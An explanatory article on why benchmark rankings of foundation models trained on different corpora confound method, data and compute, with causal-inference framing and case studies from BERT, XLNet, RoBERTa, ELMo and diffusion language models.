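# Comparing foundation models that were trained and tested on different data

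## What is being compared when two foundation models are ranked

A foundation model is a machine-learning model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Chatbots run on foundation models for text, and researchers have made others for photographs and medical scans. Developers mostly compare foundation models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Each model gets a score on the benchmark, and developers rank the models by their scores.

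Two foundation models near the top of a ranking usually differ in size, training method, amount of computing used and training data, and their scores reflect all of these differences together.

### From corpus to score

Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a good example because its developers released the data and code along with the models. Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns from a large body of data, the pretraining corpus, before anyone adapts it to a particular task. During pretraining, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The model's parameters are the adjustable numbers used to compute each prediction from the preceding text, and the training software changes them slightly after each batch of text to improve the predictions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues,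 2025) describes a model with 32 billion parameters and a corpus of about 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic PDFs, code repositories and similar sources. The 32B model was trained on 5.5 trillion of these tokens.

Two much shorter stages followed, one heavy on maths and code problems and the other on long documents. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but little else. Post-training on worked examples, preference comparisons and problems with checkable answers then turns it into a model that follows instructions or reasons step by step.

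A downstream task is any task on which someone uses or tests a pretrained model. In a zero-shot test, the model gets only the question. In a few-shot test, the prompt also contains a few solved examples, but the model's parameters do not change. Fine-tuning does change them, because the tester trains the model further on examples of the task before the test. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems, the Olmo 3 32B base model scored 80.6 percent without the testers fine-tuning it on the benchmark, compared with 81.1 percent for Qwen 2.5 32B, an Alibaba model of the same size.

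Image models often need a different kind of test because many of them don't produce answers. DINOv3, from Meta, turns a picture into lists of numbers, called features. It learned to do this without labels, through a method in which a student network learns to match a teacher network's output. According to *UltraBench 2* (2026), an evaluation of image models on ultrasound scans, DINOv3's training corpus consists of 1.689 billion curated images from public Instagram posts. To get a benchmark score from such a model, researchers commonly fit a linear probe. They freeze the model, run labelled images through it, and train a simple classifier that only takes weighted sums of the features.

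*CanViT* (2026) describes the probing setup for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. The model takes each image at 512 by 512 pixels and cuts it into 1,024 patches, and the probe receives a single summary vector from the model's last layer. Probes fitted this way to five smaller DINOv3 models matched or beat the accuracies that DINOv3's developers had reported. So even when the model is frozen, the score can depend slightly on who trained the probe.

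*DINOv3* (2025) reports an average linear-probe accuracy across twelve small image datasets of 93.0 percent for the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 and 90.2 percent for Web-DINO, a competing model of the same size. The two models tie at 95.0 percent on cars, but DINOv3 leads by 92.4 to 78.9 on bird species, which alone accounts for 1.1 points of the 2.8-point average gap. DINOv3 was trained with a new technique and on its own corpus, and the average does not show how much each contributed to its lead.

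The choice between frozen features and fine-tuning has mattered for language models too. Nityasya, Wibowo and colleagues (2023) point out in *On "Scientific Debt" in NLP* that BERT, an influential language model of 2018, beat its predecessor ELMo when the whole of BERT was fine-tuned, whereas ELMo's developers had used frozen features. The difference in published scores therefore reflected how people had adapted the models as well as the models themselves.

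### When rivals shared a training set

Older machine-learning contests left much less doubt about what was being compared, because all competitors used the same data. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes the usual arrangement, called the common task framework. Organisers publish a training dataset, competitors each use it to learn a prediction rule, and a referee scores the rules on test data that no competitor has seen. If one paper instead applies algorithm A to dataset alpha and another applies algorithm B to dataset beta, a reader can't easily tell whether A is the better algorithm or alpha is the easier dataset.

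For classification in the ImageNet (2014) challenge, every team received the same 1.2 million labelled training images, and the organisers withheld the labels of the test images. They ran two tracks, one for entries that used only the provided data and one for entries that used any other data. Even a team that built an object detector on features pretrained on the challenge's own classification images had to enter the external-data track.

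In the ImageNet detection results, the order of two teams depends on whether runs that used outside data are ranked separately. A team from the University of Amsterdam and Euvision Technologies entered two runs, both described as deep learning combined with selective search (a way of proposing image regions that might contain an object). One run learned only from the provided data and scored a mean average precision, the contest's measure of detection accuracy, of 32.0 percent. The other also learned from extra ImageNet images and scored 35.4 percent. Microsoft's team scored 35.1 percent with no outside data. Microsoft therefore finishes three points ahead of Amsterdam on the provided-data track, but would finish behind Amsterdam if the tracks were merged, even with both teams' methods unchanged.

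On the provided-data track, differences between entries couldn't come from access to different training data. They could still come from other choices, such as how many networks an entry combined. Microsoft scored 35.1 by combining several networks and 31.8 with a single network, so combining networks raised its score about as much as extra images raised Amsterdam's. But readers could fairly compare how well each approach used a given dataset.

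The ranking of architectures on ImageNet also held on a very different dataset. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt describes ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to resemble ImageNet only in size. When researchers retrained the main architectures of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the architectures finished in the same order. Accuracy figures tend not to carry over even between similar datasets, so the lasting result of these benchmarks was the order of the methods. The researchers could check that order on ImageNot because they could again train every architecture on the same images.

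Language modelling ended this arrangement because next-token prediction needs no human labels. Companies could train on nearly anything they found on the internet, and each assembled its own corpus. Evaluators now, in Hardt's words, "don't know and can't control what training data the model saw". *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes the same problem in image and vision-language models, where large companies usually train on different datasets and share only the benchmarks, so better results may simply come from different pretraining data.

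Researchers still test their models on the same benchmarks but no longer train them on the same data, so only half of the common task framework survives. They also still treat the results as evidence about methods. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the case for a new algorithm still depends largely on beating the previous best score on a relevant benchmark. That standard was reasonable when models shared a training set. Without one, a record score shows that some combination of data, method, size and computing works well, which is useful to know but doesn't show how much the method contributed.

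Retraining the competing models on one corpus would restore the old guarantee, but it would be expensive. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of their first 32B reasoning model at about $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That figure covers applying a finished recipe and includes little of the research that led to it. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) note in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that frontier developers make design decisions at a scale where they can train a model only once.

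### Pretraining compute

Because rival models now differ in how much training they received, comparisons often start from a measure of it. Pretraining compute is the arithmetic spent on pretraining, and for language models the standard estimate is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $C$ counts floating-point operations (FLOPs), meaning single additions or multiplications. The 6 is a count of operations per parameter per token. Making the prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many again.

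For Olmo 3 32B, the formula gives

$$C \approx 6 \times (32 \times 10^{9}) \times (5.5 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.06 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOPs.}$$

We can check this estimate against the hardware. Ettinger and colleagues report that each chip processed 1,960 tokens per second while running at about 41 percent of its capacity. The formula converts that speed to $3.8 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, or 38 percent of an H100's rated peak of roughly $9.9 \times 10^{14}$. The estimate is a little low, partly because it omits some of the computation that relates tokens to one another, but it is good enough for comparing models whose compute differs severalfold.

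The same amount of compute can train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many. A 64-billion-parameter model trained on 2.75 trillion tokens would have the same $C$ as Olmo 3 32B. A common reference point is 20 tokens per parameter, which gives a model with 100 million parameters 2 billion tokens. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses this ratio to label its small test models. Olmo 3 32B had about 172 tokens per parameter, more than eight times as many. The formula can also be used to calculate how many tokens a compute budget allows. With $6 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs, a model with 113 million parameters can be trained on roughly 8.8 billion tokens.

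The compute estimate covers only pretraining, and post-training is no longer negligible. To produce the updated Olmo 3.1 reasoning model, Ai2 continued one reinforcement-learning run for 21 days on 224 chips, which is more than a tenth of the chip time that the main pretraining phase took. The estimate is even less complete for distilled models such as the smaller DINOv3 models, including one with 86 million parameters, which were distilled from the 7-billion-parameter one. An estimate based on their own size would miss most of the computing behind them. The biggest omission for comparing models trained on different data is what the tokens contain, because $D$ only counts them. Two developers can use exactly the same compute while one trains on raw web text and the other on carefully filtered text full of worked maths problems.

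### Three questions behind one ranking

People consult the same score table for quite different reasons, and it helps to write the questions down separately:

- Which released model should someone use?
- Which training method is better?
- Who is ahead, and how fast is the field moving?

Ettinger and colleagues compare Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, Ai2's updated reasoning model, with Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B on sixteen benchmarks and find that Qwen 3 leads on nine and Olmo on seven. They also say that Olmo trained on about a sixth as many tokens, which for models of equal size means about a sixth of the pretraining compute.

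Someone choosing a model to use can mostly ignore differences in training data, because a good answer is equally useful whether it comes from the architecture or the corpus. They need a test that resembles their intended use. For competition mathematics they might prefer Olmo, which scored 78.1 on the AIME 2025 problems, compared with 70.9 for Qwen. For graduate-level science questions they might prefer Qwen, which scored 67.3 on the GPQA benchmark, compared with 57.5 for Olmo. Training data can still mislead this user if they included the test items, because the score would then overstate how well the model answers new questions.

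The right comparison also depends on how the user plans to use the model. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) distinguishes a model's performance as released from the performance it can reach after adaptation. Direct evaluation, the paper's term for testing models as released, suits someone who will deploy the model unchanged. A company that intends to fine-tune on its own documents needs to know how well each model will perform afterwards, because fine-tuning may change which model is best.

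For a researcher asking which training method is better, training data are a confounder, because they vary along with the method and also affect the score. König and colleagues use the term training recipe for everything a developer controls in training, including the architecture, data and random seeds. A question about method asks how the score would change if the developer altered one part of the recipe and kept the rest the same. Comparing Olmo 3.1 with Qwen 3 can't answer that question. Olmo nearly tied Qwen with a sixth of the training tokens, which might be because its method was better, because its corpus was better, or because Qwen's last several trillion tokens added little. The scores are consistent with all three explanations. Outsiders also can't compare the two models before post-training, because Alibaba has not released a base model for Qwen 3 32B. Nityasya and colleagues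 liken this kind of evidence to a drug trial in which patients take drug A ten times a day and drug B twice.

Ai2's later work on Olmo Hybrid comes closer to what the researcher needs because Ai2 chose a comparison that would isolate one change, which a leaderboard doesn't do. Olmo Hybrid combines the transformer, the architecture of most current language models, with recurrent layers, which process text through a running summary. In what Ai2 describes as a controlled comparison with Olmo 3 7B, it reached the same accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49 percent fewer training tokens. How much of that difference comes from the architecture depends on how closely the rest of the training recipe matched.

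Questions about who is ahead mix the two uses. If "ahead" means having the more capable model today, the data belong in the comparison, just as they do for the user. But people who ask usually also want to know which laboratory has the better ideas or how long a rival would need to catch up, and those answers depend heavily on the source of the lead. A competitor can copy a published method within months. A lead based on a private corpus may last longer, and one based on using six times the compute lasts until a competitor raises the money to match it.

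Measurements of how fast the field is progressing have the same problem. König and colleagues cite evidence that newer model families need much less compute than older ones to reach a given benchmark score. That is real progress in training recipes as a whole, but newer architectures and algorithms may not account for all of it, because over the same years developers increasingly chose training data that reflected the benchmark tasks. The drop in compute could therefore come from rapid improvement in methods, or from slower improvement in methods combined with training data much better suited to the benchmarks.

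## Why a higher score does not show which ingredient caused it

The claim that a training method raised a model's score is a causal one. It implies that the same developer, with the same data and computing budget, would have produced a lower-scoring model without the method. Leaderboards rarely include the score without the method, because the developer usually trains only one of the two models. König and colleagues therefore treat research on foundation models as a problem in causal inference, the branch of statistics that doctors and social scientists use to estimate a treatment's effect.

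### The effect of one change to a recipe

They define the recipe-specific treatment effect as

$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \mathbb{E}[\,y(a) \mid \psi\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,y(\varnothing) \mid \psi\,]$$

Here $\psi$ is the developer's starting training recipe, and the treatment $a$ is a change to that recipe. The outcome $y$ is whatever the researcher measures, such as a benchmark score. It is $y(a)$ if the developer makes the change and $y(\varnothing)$ if the developer does not. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the random variation between training runs, so the effect $\tau$ is the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it. For example, $\psi$ could be the Olmo 3 recipe, $a$ the addition of more maths text to the corpus, and $y$ the score on GSM8K.

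Both terms have the same $\psi$, so $a$ is the only systematic difference between them, unlike in a comparison of two laboratories' published scores. The definition also allows the same change to affect different recipes differently, which matters a lot.

### Method and data in a two-by-two table

Consider an invented example. One laboratory trains a model with method A on a small corpus and publishes a score of 60. A competitor trains a model with method B on a large corpus and publishes a score of 67. Nobody trains the other two combinations, but suppose we somehow know how they would have scored:

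| Invented scores | Small corpus | Large corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 60 (published) | 66 |
| Method B | 61 | 67 (published) |

The published gap is 7 points. Switching to the large corpus adds 6 points with either method, and switching from method A to method B adds 1 point on either corpus, so crediting method B with the whole gap overstates its effect sevenfold.

The effects of method and corpus on the score are confounded, possibly because both depend on how much money a laboratory has. A richer laboratory is more likely to try a new method and to assemble a large corpus, and a large corpus raises the score whatever the method.

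Now change one of the unpublished cells, so that method B works badly on the small corpus:

| Invented scores | Small corpus | Large corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 60 (published) | 66 |
| Method B | 57 | 67 (published) |

The published scores are the same as before, but A is now 3 points better on the small corpus and B is 1 point better on the large one, so which method is better depends on the corpus. Averaging the two effects gives A a lead of 1 point, which would mislead anyone who has the large corpus. How we divide the 7 points between method and data also depends on which we change first. If we change the corpus first, the corpus contributes 6 points and the method 1. If we change the method first, the corpus contributes 10 points and the method −3.

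The effect of a model's architecture can depend on how much training data it gets, which statisticians call an interaction. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer to images and compared it with ResNets, an established family of networks designed around the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. They trained both on random subsets of one Google dataset, with the same settings at every size. On 9 million images, a small Vision Transformer did much worse than a ResNet of similar computational cost. On 90 million or more it did better, and a larger pair of models showed the same reversal. Two laboratories running careful experiments with different amounts of data could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which architecture is better, each correct for the amount of data it used.

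Something similar happens with text. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict tokens from left to right. Diffusion language models instead learn to fill in tokens hidden at random positions. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models of both kinds on 96 billion tokens, including repeats, and varied how many were unique. The diffusion models finished ahead when there was little unique data, and the autoregressive models finished ahead when there was plenty. Diffusion models overtook autoregressive ones later in training when the data was better, and earlier when the models were larger.

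Even on a fixed corpus, which method scores better can depend on the training settings. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared diffusion and autoregressive models on 100 million unique tokens. They first used the same mild weight decay as earlier studies. Weight decay shrinks parameters during training, which discourages memorisation. Their 257-million-parameter diffusion model reached a validation loss (a measure of prediction error on unseen text) of 3.60, against 3.88 for the autoregressive model. With much stronger weight decay, the losses were 3.48 for diffusion and 3.42 for autoregressive. Xu and colleagues call these results comparable, because the diffusion figure is only an upper bound on that model's true loss.

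Ni and colleagues found that adding noise to autoregressive training helped but did not close the gap with diffusion. Xu and colleagues' evidence seems stronger, since they reproduced the diffusion lead before removing it. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) also reports that autoregressive models can match diffusion when trained with dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) and weight decay. Training both methods with identical settings does not make the comparison fair if those settings suit one method better.

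How much a method helps depends on the other methods used with it, as well as on the data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much compute each of several improvements saved over an LSTM, the leading type of language model before the transformer. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Combining the reported gains of individual methods can therefore greatly overestimate the total gain.

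### Four ways for a comparison to fail

König and colleagues borrow four kinds of validity from the social sciences. A comparison can pass on three of them and still mislead.

Statistical validity concerns whether the measured difference is reliable, given a limited and noisy sample. Dosovitskiy and colleagues write that one of their Vision Transformers beat BiT-L, a large ResNet pretrained on the same images, on all tasks. But on VTAB, a suite of 19 image tasks, the transformer averaged 76.28 and BiT-L 76.29. The standard deviations over three fine-tuning runs were 0.46 and 1.70, which gives the difference a standard error of about one point, so these results can't establish which model is better on VTAB. The transformer's lead on ImageNet, 87.76 to 87.54, is much larger than the noise between runs. However, only the fine-tuning was repeated, so we don't know how much the scores would vary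 if someone repeated the pretraining.

A reliable difference between models can still be attributed to the wrong cause. A comparison has internal validity if the difference reflects a causal effect, and confounding is the usual reason it doesn't. Earlier studies had found that diffusion language models needed up to 16 times as much compute as autoregressive models to reach the same loss. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that these studies had increased compute and unique data together, so it is unclear whether diffusion needed 16 times the compute or 16 times the data.

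Prabhudesai and colleagues fixed the unique data at 100 million tokens and trained for many passes. After one pass, the autoregressive model had a loss of 7.07 and the diffusion model 10.65. With repeated passes, the autoregressive model's best loss was 3.71 and the diffusion model's was 3.55. Xu and colleagues' result casts doubt on the diffusion model's final lead, because Prabhudesai and colleagues also used mild weight decay. But the experiment shows that diffusion models can make up most of their initial deficit without new data.

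A real effect has external validity if it carries over to the recipe someone cares about. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers with at most 29 million parameters. At a fairly high loss, the transformer was 7.9 times as compute-efficient as the LSTM. At a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach, it was 29 times as efficient, and they extrapolated an advantage of about 77 times at the compute budgets of 2017. A researcher who ran only the smallest comparison would have correctly measured the transformer's advantage at that scale but badly underestimated it at the scale where developers used it.

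Construct validity concerns whether researchers changed and measured the things their question is about. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the scoring behind the 16-fold figure. Researchers had used the exact loss for autoregressive models but an upper bound on the loss for diffusion models. The bound also averaged over random token orders, although people who use these models don't generate text in random order. With this scoring, diffusion models needed 17.8 times as much compute as autoregressive models. When Wang and colleagues rescored the same trained models with the exact loss for the order in which diffusion models usually generate text, the figure fell to 12.8, so the scoring method accounted for more than a quarter of the apparent gap.

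The treatment can be ambiguous too. Wang and colleagues reduced the figure to 3.0 by using a different architecture and training on blocks of four tokens. Their model works through the blocks from left to right and uses diffusion only within each one. With blocks of one token, it would be autoregressive. The measured disadvantage of diffusion therefore depends partly on how much of the left-to-right method a researcher still counts as diffusion.

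### Why released models cannot settle the question

Since training new models is expensive, it is tempting to collect the scores of many released models and compare those that used method B with those that used method A. That comparison gives the effect of the method only if the two groups are exchangeable. Write $y(t)$ for the score that a model would get if its developer used method $t$, and $T$ for the method that the developer really used. Exchangeability requires

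$$y(t) \perp T \quad \text{for every } t,$$

where $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of". In other words, the developers who chose B must not have been in a position to score higher or lower than the others would have done with the same method.

The invented laboratories do not meet this condition. In the first table, the laboratory with the large corpus scored 67 with method B, but the laboratory with the small corpus would have scored 61 with it. The laboratory that used B therefore had an advantage unrelated to B.

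Nobody can detect the violation from the released scores alone, because each model has only one score, and the score it would have had under the other method is missing. The two invented tables have the same published cells but differ on whether B helps on a small corpus, so no analysis of those cells could distinguish between them. Adding a thousand laboratories that also trained A on the small corpus or B on the large one wouldn't help. If some of them had trained A on the large corpus, an analyst could compare models with similar corpora, but would have to know what the corpora were and assume that nothing else important differed.

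Developers' decisions make exchangeability unlikely. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) argues that laboratories choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their algorithms work. A laboratory with excellent algorithms might outperform its competitors with a modest dataset and collect no more data. Or the laboratories with the best algorithms might also have the best data engineers and so the largest datasets.

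These two possibilities bias the results in opposite directions. Whitfill simulated models whose data efficiency improved by 45 percent a year, using the dataset sizes and dates of real models. The standard analysis estimated 16.5 percent a year when better algorithms tended to go with larger datasets (a correlation of 0.5), and 93 percent when they tended to go with smaller ones (−0.5). Whitfill warns against taking the exact numbers seriously, because they depend on how much algorithms are assumed to vary.

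Calendar time is another confounder, to which König and colleagues give particular attention, because new architectures and new corpora arrive in the same years. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, describe how much both have changed. GPT-2 came out in 2019 and was trained mostly on OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, open corpora such as UltraFineWeb drew on scrapes of the whole internet, and their developers had trained classifiers to predict which pages would improve a model. Over the same period, researchers replaced optimisers, activation functions and much else in the models. The difference in score between an old model and a new one therefore reflects all these changes at once. A 2025 architecture trained on a 2019 corpus would help separate them, but few developers have any reason to release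 one.

Selective reporting can also spoil a comparison. König and colleagues cite evidence that some laboratories test many private variants and publish only the best score. Part of such a laboratory's lead comes from making more attempts.

### What the cheaper substitutes assume

The ideal experiment would train many full-size models with the change and many without it, with everything else the same. Nobody can afford this at the frontier. König and colleagues argue that there is "no free lunch" because each substitute that uses less compute relies on an assumption, which researchers often leave unstated and sometimes cannot test.

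The most common substitute is a smaller model. If $\psi'$ is a scaled-down version of the recipe $\psi$, the simplest use of small models assumes that

$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \tau(a, y; \psi').$$

More sophisticated studies let the effect change with model size but assume that it changes predictably. This can work well, as when DeepSeek's developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used a thousandth of the compute. But it can also fail. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ranked 23 training datasets using a 125-million-parameter model at a common learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. The ranking disagreed severely with the one from 1-billion-parameter models tuned separately for each dataset. For one pair of datasets, slightly increasing the small model's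 learning rate reversed the order. A far lower learning rate brought the small and large rankings into close agreement, but the researchers knew this only because they had also trained the larger models.

Researchers can instead keep the full-size model and use less compute to make the change, for instance by fine-tuning on some text to study the effect of pretraining on it. This threatens construct validity. In privacy research, fine-tuning usually repeats the text several times, whereas pretraining may include it only once, and its effect on the model may fade as training continues. König and colleagues conclude that such experiments tend to overestimate how much private text a pretrained model would leak.

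Studies of released models involve no training, but they need exchangeability. They also tend to pool many model families to get a large enough sample, so they estimate an average effect across recipes. That average may be wrong for every recipe in the sample, as in the second invented table.

Researchers can also run many small experiments inside one training run by treating each document as a separate experimental subject. To measure memorisation at full scale, they compare the model's loss on documents it trained on with its loss on similar documents it never saw. They must assume that training on one document doesn't affect the model's behaviour on another, even though all the documents alter the same parameters. This approach can't compare two architectures either, because the run uses only one.

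Assuming exchangeability is riskier than assuming that small models predict large ones, because it is harder to check. A developer can check a prediction from small models by training one large model, as DeepSeek did. Checking exchangeability would require retraining the released models with the other method, which would make the observational study unnecessary.

### Whether only the final score matters

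One might object that the cause of a higher score doesn't matter in practice, because people use whole models, never a method in isolation.

The objection mostly holds for someone choosing a released model, who should take the one with 67 in both invented tables.

The objection is wrong for someone choosing a training method. Suppose a team with the small corpus sees the published scores and switches from A to B. In the second table, its score drops from 60 to 57. König and colleagues' definition does allow method and corpus to be credited as a package, since $a$ can be a change to both at once, and the effect of the package is 7 points. But a team that can't obtain the large corpus can't adopt the package.

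Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) compares whole recipes. The company reports that its model matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with about a fiftieth of the compute, and attributes its progress to "algorithmic efficiency". The advantage varies with the test. Against DeepSeek V4 Pro it is 48-fold on private code and 127-fold on maths, while against Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra it is 47-fold on code but only 15-fold on maths. Differences in how much maths each corpus contains could produce this pattern, though methods can also suit some subjects better than others. To reproduce the gain, a competitor would need to know whether it came from the algorithm or the data.

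A final score only partly shows who is ahead, because it can't show how fast methods are improving. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better data. Patel and Han say that a naive reading of their result would also credit data engineering with most of the progress from 2019 to 2024.

Growing compute also makes it harder to tell what caused a gain, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases with compute, and compute budgets for notable models have grown about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token. The efficiency of these models rises by about 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary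 transformer. A forecaster who extrapolated the 63 percent would expect the gains to continue even if compute budgets stopped growing, whereas on Gundlach and colleagues' account the gains would stop too.

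## Comparing training methods on the same pretraining data

The most direct way to find out whether one training method is better than another is to use both on the same corpus, which fills in one of the cells that the two invented laboratories left empty. In this kind of controlled comparison, researchers train models specifically for the test, varying one ingredient and holding the others fixed. Because the same researchers train both models, they don't have to assume that the developers who chose each method were otherwise alike. But the extra training costs money, and many things besides the corpus can still differ.

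### BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa

The language models of 2018 to 2020 are a good historical case because several teams retrained them on shared data. BERT, released in October 2018, learns by masked language modelling, which means predicting hidden tokens, about 15 percent of the total, from the text on both sides. Two successors, XLNet and RoBERTa, outscored it on the main benchmarks in the summer of 2019. XLNet predicts tokens one at a time in a random order, which also lets it use text on both sides. RoBERTa keeps BERT's architecture and masked-token objective but changes the training settings and the data.

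*On the Comparability of Pre-trained Language Models* (Aßenmacher and Heumann, 2020) lists other differences between these models. BERT's corpus was 13 GB of text, XLNet's 126 GB and RoBERTa's 160 GB. These figures are uncertain, since the file sizes in the XLNet paper add up to 158 GB. Aßenmacher and Heumann also estimate that the largest XLNet took at least five times as much computing as the largest BERT.

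The leaderboard of GLUE, a set of nine sentence-understanding tasks, added another confounder because the XLNet and RoBERTa entries were ensembles of several networks, while BERT's was a single model. XLNet's ensemble led BERT-Large, the bigger of the two BERT models, by 7.9 points. When Aßenmacher and Heumann compared single models on GLUE's development data, the lead was 3.4 points. The two leads are only roughly comparable because they come from different test items, but ensembling may account for more than half of the leaderboard gap.

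XLNet's developers trained a version on BERT's corpus with BERT's settings. In MNLI, one of the GLUE tasks, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The first published XLNet scored 89.8 on it and BERT-Large scored 86.6, a lead of 3.2 points. The version trained on BERT's corpus scored 88.4, which cuts the lead to 1.8. *XLNet* (2019) compares this version with the best of three BERT variants, which scored 87.3, leaving a lead of 1.1 points, about a third of the original.

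Even that remainder isn't all due to the random-order objective. The smaller XLNet-Base has the same size and corpus as BERT-Base and beats it by 5.0 points on SQuAD 2.0, a test of finding answers in Wikipedia passages. XLNet's developers also trained a model that combined a BERT-like objective with XLNet's underlying architecture, a transformer variant that carries information over from earlier stretches of text. That model beat BERT-Base by 3.3 points, so the new objective added only 1.8 (the figures don't sum to 5.0 because of rounding). On RACE, a set of English reading exams, XLNet-Base leads by only one or two points, depending on which published BERT score one uses. Aßenmacher and Heumann had expected a bigger lead, given how well the large XLNet had done on RACE compared with BERT.

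*RoBERTa* (2019) separates more data from longer training by changing them one after the other:

| Model | Text | Training steps | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 13 GB | 1,000,000 (small batches) | 81.8 | 86.6 |
| RoBERTa | 16 GB | 100,000 | 87.3 | 89.0 |
| RoBERTa | 160 GB | 100,000 | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| RoBERTa | 160 GB | 300,000 | 88.7 | 90.0 |
| RoBERTa | 160 GB | 500,000 | 89.4 | 90.2 |

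RoBERTa scores 7.6 points higher than BERT on SQuAD 2.0. It gained 5.5 of those points while training on nearly the same text as BERT, Wikipedia and a collection of books. Using ten times as much text added 0.4 points, and training five times as long on that larger corpus added another 1.7. A reader who knew only the corpus sizes would probably have attributed much more of the gain to the data.

The table doesn't show how much data matters in general, though. RoBERTa's 100,000 steps covered about three times as many text sequences as BERT's training because its batches were much larger, so the first 5.5 points partly reflect extra training. The researchers also didn't train for 500,000 steps on the small corpus. If that run had gained less than 1.7 points, as it might have, the large corpus would explain part of that gain. They also note that they increased the size and the diversity of the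 text together.

On the small corpus, RoBERTa beat XLNet on MNLI (89.0 to 88.4) and trailed it on SQuAD 2.0 (87.3 to 87.8). With tuning, BERT's old objective was therefore about as good as XLNet's new one. XLNet's developers then retrained their model with RoBERTa's settings, and it moved ahead again on most tasks, including SQuAD 2.0 (90.6 to 89.4). Each model again used its own large corpus in this last comparison, and the more recently tuned model led.

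Aßenmacher and Heumann conclude that researchers shouldn't simply write that architecture A is superior to architecture B on task X. They propose that such a claim should also state how large and how good the pretraining corpus was, what kind of text it held and how long pretraining lasted. They are right, because the winner can depend on the corpus, as in the second invented table. They also point out that comparisons on BERT's corpus don't show how BERT would have done with more text. Others can't easily repeat these comparisons, because the book collection is no longer available for download.

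### Retraining BERT's predecessors

BERT had outperformed two earlier models, ELMo and OpenAI's GPT-1. GPT-1 predicts each token from the text to its left. ELMo combines a network that reads left to right with one that reads right to left. Nityasya and colleagues retrained all three models on BERT's corpus of about 3.3 billion words. They used one codebase, one tokenizer and BERT-Base's 110-million-parameter transformer architecture, and changed only the training objective and the direction in which each network read the text. They also put similar effort into tuning each model, trying 42 combinations of fine-tuning settings and random seeds per task.

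| Average GLUE score | Published | Rerun, 1,000,000 steps | Rerun, 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.1 | 78.0 | 74.8 |
| GPT-1 | 74.4 | 75.4 | 74.3 |
| ELMo | 70.3 | 76.8 | not run |
| Two GPT-1 models, one in each direction | none | 76.3 | 75.9 |

BERT's lead over ELMo shrank from 8.8 points to 1.2 in the reruns. BERT's novelty was its masked-token objective, so most of what looked like the benefit of that objective must have come from elsewhere. The reruns are a clean test of the objective, but Nityasya and colleagues made several other changes to ELMo at the same time. They trained it on BERT's larger corpus, replaced its LSTMs with a transformer, and fine-tuned the whole network instead of using frozen features. They also changed how ELMo combines its two directions, which they found was worth about half a point. ELMo's 6.5-point gain therefore can't be divided between data,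 architecture and fine-tuning.

BERT's lead over GPT-1 fell from 4.7 points to 2.6, but about half of that change came from the BERT rerun scoring 1.1 points below the published BERT. Most of that 1.1-point drop comes from one small task, RTE, where BERT's score fell from 66.4 to 61.0.

The rerun GPT-1's MNLI score of 87.4 also looks wrong, because it is higher than BERT-Large's score, while an ensemble of two such GPT-1 models scores only 83.5. If the true figure is nearer 83, GPT-1's average falls to about 74.8 and BERT leads by 3.2 points, so BERT's lower score would explain most of the narrowing. The result for ELMo doesn't depend on this number.

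ELMo and the model in the last row of the table use two networks where BERT uses one, so their scores might be due to size alone. Nityasya and colleagues checked this by combining two left-to-right models, which scored 75.6, barely better than one. A pair that read in opposite directions scored 76.3. Seeing the text on both sides therefore helps, but a model can get much of the benefit without masked-token training.

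The ranking changes after only 200,000 steps, a fifth of the full training. BERT leads GPT-1 by just half a point, and the pair of one-directional models beats BERT by 1.1 points. This is probably because masked language modelling predicts only about 15 percent of the tokens in each batch, whereas a left-to-right model predicts every token and so learns more from each pass. A team with little computing power would reasonably choose the pair of one-directional models, even though BERT beats it after full training.

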